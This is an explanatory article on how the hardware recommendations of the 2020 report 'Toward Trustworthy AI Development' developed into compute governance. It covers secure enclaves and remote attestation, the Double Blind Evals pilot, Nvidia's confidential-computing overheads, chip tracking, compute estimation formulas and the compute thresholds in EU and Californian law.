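# The hardware recommendations of "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) and what followed from them

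## The April 2020 report and its case for hardware

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020, is a report on how AI developers could give outsiders evidence for their claims about their systems. Its 59 authors included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who was listed first, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The others came from Google, Intel, the RAND Corporation, many universities, and Washington think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When the report came out, more than 80 organisations had already published ethical principles for AI, but the principles were not binding and outsiders had few ways to tell whether a company followed them.

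The project began in April 2019 with a workshop of 35 people in San Francisco on trust in AI development in general. Over the following year, comments from reviewers led the organisers to narrow the subject to verifiable claims. Specialists drafted the parts on their own fields, and outside readers commented on particular portions, but the report as a whole never went through formal peer review. Not all 59 authors endorsed everything in it. Five corresponding authors took responsibility for the full text, and the others contributed ideas, writing or comments to some part of it.

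Brundage and colleagues make ten recommendations and sort them under institutions, software and hardware. The four on institutions call for a task force on third-party auditing, "red team" exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws, bounties for outsiders who find bias or safety problems, and more sharing of information about incidents. The three on software concern audit trails for safety-critical systems, research into how models arrive at their outputs, and machine-learning tools that protect private data.

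The last three concern hardware:

- Recommendation 8 asks industry and academia to develop security features for AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations), or else to establish good practice for using secure hardware in machine learning.
- Recommendation 9 asks at least one AI laboratory to account in great detail for the computing power that a single project uses.
- Recommendation 10 asks governments to fund much more computing power for academic researchers, so that they can check what industry claims.

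### Verifiable claims

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a statement that is precise enough to be false and that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. One of its examples is a developer's promise to "adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified". An auditor can check the access logs against the protocols, and a single breach refutes the promise. The same list of developers' statements includes a broad promise to act in line with society's interests, but it is hard to think of a finding that would refute it.

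"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" uses "verification" to mean gathering evidence that makes a claim more or less likely. This is a weaker standard than formal verification in computer science, which is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit has some property. The report borrows from the "assurance cases" used in nuclear power and aviation. An assurance case breaks a main claim, such as that a power plant is safe, into smaller claims and gives an explicit argument linking each one to test results, design documents or operating experience. A regulator who finds the argument unconvincing can refuse certification.

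Much of the urgency comes from competition. Suppose two companies that build autonomous vehicles are each willing to spend another six months on safety tests if the other does the same. Neither can see inside the other's laboratory, and either could promise to run the tests and then not do so. A company that trusts its rival's promise may lose the market to a competitor that skipped the tests, so each has a reason to skip them first. Brundage and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and they argue that evidence about one another's conduct would relieve some of the pressure. The argument works only if both companies would prefer mutual restraint. If one intends to cut corners whatever the other does, better evidence would reveal this but not change its motive.

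The authors have two other reasons for wanting checkable claims, neither of which depends on a race. They think people whom AI may harm deserve the means to scrutinise those who build it. Also, once a kind of claim can be checked, customers and legislators can start to demand it, which raises the standard for everybody.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" acknowledges that its recommendations would not be enough to make developers behave responsibly. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. An auditor can confirm a system's score on one safety test far more easily than its overall safety. A claim that someone could check may also go unchecked, because consumers who say they value privacy often choose convenience or a familiar brand. Even after a claim is shown to be false, the people it harms may lack the power to force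 a correction. The report looks to regulation to supply some of that power.

The limit on generality especially affects hardware. A chip can provide good evidence about which program ran on it, or for how long, but almost none about whether the program was a good idea.

### What hardware can contribute

AI systems run on physical machines, and the processing power they use is called compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in floating-point form, which is similar to scientific notation but in binary. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second, often confusingly written as FLOPS. Most large training runs use AI accelerators, which include Google's TPUs and the graphics processors, or GPUs, that Nvidia sells to data centres.

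Brundage and colleagues see three uses for hardware in checking claims. First, it can secure data and models, because a chip's physical layout can isolate a computation from the rest of the machine more firmly than software alone can. Second, it can show what an organisation does with its computers. If an auditor learns that a company has far more computing power than its declared project used, the auditor has reason to ask about the rest. Third, and less directly, people need hardware to test others' claims, for instance by rebuilding a system to see whether it behaves as its maker promised, and without it they have to take the maker's word.

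That last point rests on two assumptions, both of which the report qualifies. The first is that more compute makes for more powerful AI, though the report notes that experts disagreed about this. The second is that checking a system also takes a lot of compute. Training a model uses far more compute than running it once, so a checker might need much less than the developer had. But the report responds that some models had already grown too large to run on a single computer, and that a checker may need to run a model many times to establish how it behaves. It calls this a conservative assumption and concedes that it may fail in particular cases.

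The report's short passage on cloud computing now seems to have deserved more space. Even large AI laboratories rented some or most of their machines from cloud companies, so one provider had influence over many developers. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" calls providers a promising place to intervene. They already had rules on acceptable use and ran "Know Your Customer" checks, the banking practice of establishing who a client is before serving them. Providers could extend both to cover the misuse of AI, and could set up a forum to share ways of detecting abuse. Customers, too, have reason to check, for example, whether a cloud service is running the model it advertises or has substituted a cheaper one. None of these ideas became one of the ten recommendations.

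### Arms control and the countable chip

The report's boldest statement about hardware is in an appendix on military AI. No authority stands above states to enforce arms control treaties, so each state complies largely because it expects the others to. If compliance is hard to observe, each may suspect the rest of cheating and start its own secret programme as insurance. According to the appendix, agreements tend to succeed when the line between forbidden and permitted weapons is clear, when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, when states can tell whether others comply, and when only a few states need to agree. AI looks unpromising on several of these counts because it is widely available and has both civilian and military uses, and because a weapon's software is difficult to inspect.

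"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" describes hardware as "uniquely governable, at least in principle" among the inputs to AI. A chip performs a finite, known number of operations per second and has to be made from physical materials that inspectors can count, track and examine. Anyone with a copy of code, data, ideas or a trained model can make another at almost no cost, so the spread of these inputs is hard to stop and they are a poor gauge of what a country or company can build. The report mentions export controls and on-site inspections as existing tools that might apply to hardware, and describes a hypothetical treaty that exploits a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons.

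If an owner's chips are "finite and known", multiplying their number by a chip's top speed and the seconds available gives the most computation the owner can have done. A data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations per second needs at least a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. In practice it would need longer, since chips seldom sustain their top speed. An inspector who knows the inventory can therefore rule out some projects, but needs more than a chip count to verify which of the remaining projects the owner pursued.

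In a footnote, the authors describe the discussion as exploratory and warn of major practical challenges. They wanted to prompt creative thinking about the weaponisation of AI and said they had no ready solution. The passage concerns treaties between states over weapons, chiefly lethal autonomous ones, which is a narrower subject than its most quotable phrase suggests. None of the report's ten recommendations calls for counting or tracking chips.

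### The idea before and after 2020

Hwang (2018) had already argued, in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that hardware offers a way to govern AI. Hwang complained that most writing on AI and society treated computing power only as a trigger of progress and did not examine it further. In Hwang's view, hardware and its production are more centralised and easier to monitor than software and data, and attempts to govern them are harder to evade. Hwang listed export controls, trade and industrial policy, and standards that favour particular chip designs as policy tools, and expected them to become more valuable as more people became able to use AI, because codes of ethics are harder to enforce the more people they have to cover.

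Hwang also acknowledged that the argument might eventually stop holding. Techniques that let a model learn from a handful of examples, or apply knowledge from one task to another, could reduce the need for compute. Anxiety about access to chips could itself speed up research into doing without them, which would be worse for a would-be regulator. Hwang still thought it likely that effective systems would continue to need a lot of computing power.

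Hwang attended the 2019 workshop, and Brundage and colleagues cite his 2018 paper in the second sentence of their hardware chapter. Their appendix adds the contrast between a chip, which has a fixed capacity, and code, which can be copied freely, and applies it to verifying treaties. Hwang's paper covers the supply chain and trade in more depth.

In December 2021, twelve of the report's 59 authors published a summary and update in the journal *Science*. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) presents the seven mechanisms from the report's institutional and software chapters. It omits the hardware proposals on secure chips, compute accounting and academic computing power, without explanation. One possible reason is that the article concentrates on systems at or close to deployment, where it is clearer what a system must do, while hardware is often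 of more interest at the earlier stage of training. Another is that an article of a few pages has to leave things out.

In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a full framework. It argues for "compute governance", meaning the use of control over compute, or information about it, to govern how people develop and use AI. Governments were already doing some of this. They were subsidising chip factories and paying for public supercomputers, and in October 2022 the United States had barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI. The paper argues for going further because compute matters to AI development and four properties make it feasible to govern. The amount of compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

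Detectability comes from size. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a large cluster when Sastry and colleagues wrote, draw more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Excludability means that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, and that one user's computation displaces another's. Quantifiability is the earlier point about finite operations. Chips can be counted, and their speeds are published. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

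Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

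The first row is slightly overstated. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers, as the paper points out. Training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to spot. Competitors and governments could also change the industry's current concentration.

Three capacities are supposed to follow from the four properties. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, for example through a registry of chips or reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. Such reports would extend the "Know Your Customer" idea of 2020. Allocation is the ability to influence who builds what by steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others. Enforcement is the ability to ensure that rules are followed, even through chips that stop working without a valid licence. Sastry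 and colleagues describe the enforcement ideas as highly speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable at all.

They also warn that monitoring computation can expose private lives and trade secrets, and that a government can abuse control over the supply of chips. They recommend leaving small-scale and consumer computing alone. A version of Hwang's earlier worry also applies. As algorithms and chips improve, any given capability takes less specialised hardware to reach, so more of what AI can do falls below the scale that a regulator can monitor.

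Ten of the paper's 19 authors, including Brundage and Avin, had also co-authored the 2020 report. They draw on it for a definition of AI and cite it, alongside a later study, for the observation that measures of training compute were not yet fully standardised. But their opening footnote names Hwang as among the first to highlight that compute matters to governance. Since so many of them had worked on the 2020 report, this choice is unlikely to be an oversight, and it suggests that they did not regard the report as the origin of compute governance.

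## Secure hardware for machine learning, 2020 to 2026

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer that protects a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. iPhones, for example, use one to protect the data for recognising their owners' faces. By 2020 researchers had run machine learning inside enclaves on ordinary processors and, experimentally, on GPUs. They had not done so on chips designed specifically for machine learning, such as Google's TPUs, although the most demanding models were moving to such chips.

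Recommendation 8 gives two options for addressing this gap: new security features for accelerators, or good practice with existing secure hardware. Brundage and colleagues expected the first to be expensive. Each new chip design would need fresh security work, and its maker could recover the cost only from sales of that design. Many accelerator makers were small compared with Intel or Nvidia. Some chips might also have layouts too unusual for an enclave, so engineers would have to invent something else.

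Brundage and colleagues cite Myelin, a system that Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018) presented in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, to show how enclaves affect speed and accuracy. Myelin trains a model on data from several owners who do not trust one another. Hynes and colleagues used it to train ResNet-32, an image classifier, inside an enclave on an Intel processor. One epoch, a single pass through the 50,000 training images, took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 minutes without protection. The finished model classified 90.8 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 92.4 per cent without protection, but these figures alone do not establish that the enclave caused the drop in accuracy.

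The results in the Myelin paper point to a different cause. The 90.8 per cent model also used differential privacy, a technique that limits what a finished model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Formally, a training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in a single entry and any set of outcomes *r*,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *r*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *r*] + δ.

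Myelin provides differential privacy by capping the influence of each example and adding random noise to every update of the model. When Hynes and colleagues trained ResNet-32 in the enclave without differential privacy, its accuracy was 92.4 per cent, the same as the unprotected version. Adding the noise lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. An auditor who only wants to know which program ran does not need the noise.

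Brundage and colleagues saw particular promise in a possible guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip. The model's owner could then let other people use it on their own premises without giving them a copy. This guarantee depends on remote attestation, a way to convince someone at a distance that the chip is genuine and is running the right software.

### How remote attestation works

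Suppose a developer wants to prove to an auditor that it ran a certain model on a certain safety test and got a certain score. The steps below adapt the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include Trask and Brundage, who both worked on the 2020 report.

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key. This secret is the root of trust, on which everything else rests.
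2. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test. They also agree on a hash of the model and a hash of the test. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it.
3. The developer starts the machine. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test.
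4. The auditor sends a random number. The chip puts that number into a report with all the hashes and signs it. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the developer cannot reuse one.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If any differ, the auditor stops.
6. The developer loads the model and the auditor sends the test, both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The program checks the two files against the agreed hashes, runs the test and signs the score together with the hashes.

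An auditor learns little from a matching hash without knowing what the software behind it does. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical program with the same hash. The lowest layers of firmware are closed source, so the auditor has to trust Intel or AMD for those.

The result ties a score to one exact model file. It does not show that the developer's customers are using that file. Showing that would require further attestation from the machines that serve those customers.

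### The Double Blind Evals pilot

Trask and colleagues wanted to keep test questions secret from the company whose model is being tested, because the company might train on them, deliberately or by accident. An evaluator who sends the questions to the company's model reveals them to the company. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines, but companies rarely hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a double-blind evaluation, the company loads the weights and the evaluator loads the questions into an enclave that neither can look into.

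The team tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. The questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of AVERI, the auditing institute Brundage is affiliated with, decrypted and graded the answers. A second evaluation used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute, had used only GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of test data.

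Both sides also had code they wanted to hide. The intended solution lets each party black out parts of its program, while the enclave's software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. This proved too difficult to do with Gemini, which depends on Google's proprietary functions. As a result, nobody could inspect or approve all of the code, which AVERI knew and accepted.

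Trask and colleagues showed that a large company and an outside evaluator could agree to such an arrangement and complete it. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs. They did not publish the model's scores or any measurement of the enclave's speed, and their figure of less than 5 per cent overhead comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia.

The pilot is weaker as a demonstration of trust between adversaries, because AVERI relied on Google for part of its protection against Google. The security argument assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude against the user, but in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the builds of the operating system.

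### Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia calls its version of the technology confidential computing. It introduced the feature on the H100, which it describes as the first GPU to offer it. Early access began in July 2023 and general release followed in February 2024. This largely met the first half of recommendation 8. The concern about cost raised in 2020 probably applied least to Nvidia, which sold enough chips of each design to spread the expense across them.

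The GPU works with an enclave in the machine's main processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how the two establish a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. A model's owner can withhold its decryption key until attestation has succeeded. This is close to the guarantee that a model never leaves a chip, except that large models need many chips, so the boundary has to enclose a group of them. The encrypted file can be copied anywhere, but it is useless outside machines that pass attestation, provided the software inside them does not leak the decrypted model.

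Published accounts conflict on how many GPUs confidential computing can protect together. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) writes that confidential computing does not yet support work on several GPUs at once. That claim, which comes from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, was out of date by April 2026. Eight months before, Nertney and Mandakolathur had described two ways to protect eight GPUs together. On Hopper, the H100's generation, traffic between the GPUs stays unencrypted, while Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts that traffic. NVIDIA's current compatibility list, *Supported Platforms*, includes multi-GPU setups for the H100, H200 and B200. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, puts 72 GPUs in one protected domain.

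Ansari's larger point still holds. The biggest training runs use thousands of chips, and 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 of these 72-GPU racks. Nvidia's documents describe protection within a machine or a rack, but an auditor of such a run would need evidence covering all the racks and the links between them.

Estimates of how much the protection slows computation vary enormously. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied training on several GPUs. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it answered queries while repeatedly swapping models in and out of memory. More recent figures come from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) and Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell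 GPUs* (2026). The latter compared the same work with protection on and off.

| Source | Hardware | Work | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated protection | Training | Steps take 8.68 times as long on average |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Queries, with model swapping | Throughput 31–41% lower |
| NVIDIA | B300 system | Queries | Throughput 1.0–7.5% lower |
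| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Queries, well-configured software | Throughput about 1–3% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Queries, standard software | Throughput 35–39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | Steps take 10–13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data, because the calculations inside a GPU run at nearly full speed. During training, GPUs constantly pool their results. In the common method that Lee and colleagues examined, each of *n* GPUs must encrypt or decrypt 4(*n* − 1) times per round of pooling, or 4*k*(*n* − 1) times in a training step with *k* rounds. With four GPUs, a small image model with five rounds requires 60 operations per GPU, and the largest version of GPT-2, with 142 rounds, requires 1,704. The GPT-2 model ran 41.6 times slower. Sending fewer, larger batches cut the slowdown to about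 three times.

Nvidia had not yet released the drivers for protected multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption software to imitate them. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt traffic between GPUs at close to full speed. This difference probably explains much of the drop in overhead from a factor of eight to a little over a tenth, although the models and training methods also differed.

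Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so neither source is disinterested. Asad and Grunseid do publish the unfavourable cases, but they measured only a single machine. Turning on protection blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data going to another machine has to pass through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects performance.

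### When the owner is the suspect

Nvidia markets confidential computing as a way to keep secrets from the data centre's operator. Its customers include AI companies that want to install their models on other firms' premises. A cloud provider caught spying on its tenants would lose business, so it has a strong reason not to tamper with the hardware.

The incentives change when the same hardware is used to show that its owner followed a rule. The party that must show compliance, called the prover, has a motive to forge the evidence, and may own the chips and keep them in its own building for years. The party that checks the evidence, called the verifier, may be a regulator or a rival state with no one on site.

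Enclaves are weakest against an attacker who owns the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's protection does not cover. In 2025 several academic teams published physical attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. One of them, TEE.fail, worked against recent server models. The attacks use cheap equipment and require hands-on access to the server and control of its system software, both of which an owner has. The attacker can read data that the enclave should keep secret and obtain keys that sign attestation reports. Losing the keys is worse for verification, because someone who has them can produce a convincing report about a program that never ran. The attacks also affect GPUs, because Nvidia's system depends on the enclave in the main processor.

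Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, because no chip will withstand every attack by a state. On this view, attestation has to be combined with on-site inspections. Brundage and others take a similar approach in a later framework for AI audits, which Ansari summarises. Its highest level of assurance combines hardware attestation with short-notice inspections and destructive testing of sample chips, which they concede is not yet feasible.

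### Proving that a training run kept the rules

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit set out a full, three-part system for checking compliance with rules on AI training. The title refers to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model.

First, the chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's weights and records a hash of it, which the chip stores or sends to a server that the verifier trusts. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but the owner cannot later pretend that the chip held different weights.

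The second is a training transcript, the developer's record of the data, settings and intermediate weights of each run. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from, and inspectors can repeat short stretches of the training to check whether this produces the recorded weights. A dishonest developer might try to fabricate an innocent-looking transcript that ends in the same weights as a forbidden run, so the protocol has to make that impractical. Developers also don't want inspectors to take their data. Cryptographic proofs could verify a transcript without revealing the data, but they would be too slow at this scale, so Shavit suggests repeating the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

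The third part is tracking chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock without inspectors knowing. If the register is complete, inspectors need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a forbidden run used 1 per cent of the registered chips and each of them saved a snapshot. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This calculation fails if many chips are unregistered, because those chips can never be in the sample.

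Shavit's snapshots are meant to catch the owner of the chips breaking a rule, whereas recommendation 8 concerns the theft of data and models. Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient transcript protocol to future work, and in 2026 Ansari still classed the idea as needing research and development.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* covered treaties between states in an appendix. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Brundage and three colleagues, is entirely about them. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. There are six because any one may fail. If each layer missed a violation half the time, and their failures were fully independent, all six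 would miss it once in 64 times. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attack, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse by the people who run it.

### Checks inside the chip or outside it

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of an interdisciplinary workshop, Aidan O'Gara and colleagues argue for building checks into AI chips. A suitably designed chip could report its location, how it is connected to other chips and how much computation it has done, and could enforce a policy, all without revealing its owner's model or data. Because the mechanism would be part of the chip, it would produce evidence where the computation happens and stay with the chip if it were moved. The most developed design, by Petrie and colleagues, adds a second processor inside a tamper-proof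 enclosure. This processor monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip and erases its secrets if someone breaks in.

A serious drawback of this approach is the time it would take. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Work begun in 2026 would take effect between about 2031 and 2034, and the older chips would keep running in the meantime. The approach also faces a political problem. If the United States and China made an agreement, each would have to believe that the other's chips contained no hidden functions.

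A proposal from 2026 tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. It relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. The data centre's owner also commits cryptographically to records of what its machines have done, using hashes that fix the records without disclosing them. Inspectors later spot-check some of the records against the hashes and the captured traffic. The owner does not know in advance which records they will choose, so it has to keep all of them accurate. Taps are far simpler than AI chips, so both sides can examine them more easily, and technicians could fit them to existing machines.

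A tap captures only the data entering and leaving a machine, so inspectors have to infer the calculation inside or repeat it. Repeating it is difficult because the same program can give slightly different results on different GPUs, and someone could try to hide cheating within that variation. Inspectors would also need to confirm that every cable had a tap, which, as with Shavit's register of chips, would require people to search the building.

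## Measuring the compute behind an AI system, 2020 to 2026

Monitoring large training runs requires measuring their size, and in 2020 AI developers had no agreed way to do this. In recommendation 9, Brundage and colleagues called for a detailed account of one project's computing and a report on whether others could adopt the method. They wanted the account to cover as much of the project's computing as feasible and to be more precise than the figures researchers already put in their papers.

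"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" describes several obstacles to measuring compute. Chips can store numbers in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and many training runs mix these formats to save time. An 8-bit multiplication needs much less circuitry than a 64-bit one, but a simple count of operations weights them equally. Projects may also use several kinds of chip or start from an already trained model, and it is unclear whether the earlier training belongs in the total. Without a common standard, even if developers wanted to make checkable claims about their compute, outsiders could not compare one developer's claims with another's.

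Their example is OpenAI's Dota 2 project, whose team of AI players beat the video game's world champions in 2019. Training took ten months, and the engineers repeatedly changed the network during that time while carrying over what it had learned. OpenAI put the compute for optimisation, the step that adjusts the network's weights, at 770 petaFLOP/s-days, give or take 50. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. Once the design was settled, OpenAI trained a new system from scratch with 150 petaFLOP/s-days, and it beat the old one. Either number could be given as the compute needed to build such a system. Both cover only optimisation, so they exclude the compute used to play the practice games.

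Brundage and colleagues did not want to make comprehensive accounting compulsory, because it takes effort, it was unclear what would count as success, and a method that works for a simple project might not work for a complicated one. They also left open who should see the figures, because companies have trade secrets and government laboratories have security concerns. They were hopeful mainly because a few very large cloud data centres handled a growing share of computing, so a small number of operators could spread a good method widely.

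### Two standard estimates

One common estimate starts from the model. It applies to dense language models, in which every parameter (an adjustable number in the network) helps to process every token (a word or part of a word). If the model has *P* parameters and trains on *D* tokens, the training compute *C* is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In training, working back through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more per parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

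The other estimate starts from the machines:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is the hard part. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and an outsider cannot read the figure off a specification sheet.

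The two formulas can be compared using DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. It is not a dense model, and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage on Nvidia H800s, whose peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. This implies utilisation of about 34 per cent against the 16-bit peak and 17 per cent against the 8-bit peak. Neither peak is quite the right one because of the mixed-precision problem that Brundage and colleagues described, since DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy multiplication and longer ones elsewhere.

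### Comparing declared use with capacity

Brundage and colleagues suggested that an auditor could compare an organisation's computing power with the amount it reported using, and ask about any surplus. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. They would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, 3.9 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent utilisation, and 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 30 per cent.

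The gap between these figures is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a complete training run of 10²⁵. The company's chips could average 43 per cent utilisation and complete two runs, one of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one of 10²⁵, while the company declared only the first and blamed poor utilisation for the low total. A rough count would expose a company that declared a tenth of what its chips could do, but it would miss a hidden run like this one that makes up a modest share of the total.

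Better records would narrow the range. Data centres already have software that logs how busy each machine is, but the owner controls the logs. An auditor would therefore want evidence that is hard for the owner to edit, for example from remote attestation.

### Compute thresholds in law

Since 2023 legislators have used training compute to decide which models a law covers.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Position in late 2026 |
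|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Model probably counts as general-purpose | In use, not legally binding |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Duty to report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties on transparency and incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |

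The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026 but kept the 10²⁵ threshold, as the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will do so. The developer may then argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

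Model developers have had to comply since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

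US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California adopted the same number eight months later in SB 53. Under the law, a model's compute includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law targets catastrophic risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises as including a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage.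 The law also considers revenue, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examined California's choices for implementing SB 53 in November 2026, when the state was still deciding among them. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

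### What the European Commission counts

Applying a legal threshold requires deciding which compute counts toward the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest official answer so far. Developers can use either of the two standard estimates. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

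| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All computing that updates the model's weights, including fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Earlier training of any model whose weights the new model reuses | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one |
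| | Exploratory research and failed data experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

The guidelines deal with most of the obstacles from 2020. All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Developers who use several types of chip average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. If a new model incorporates an earlier model's weights, the compute used to train the earlier model counts toward the total. These rules are partly arbitrary, especially on precision, but two developers who follow them have a fair chance of arriving at comparable numbers.

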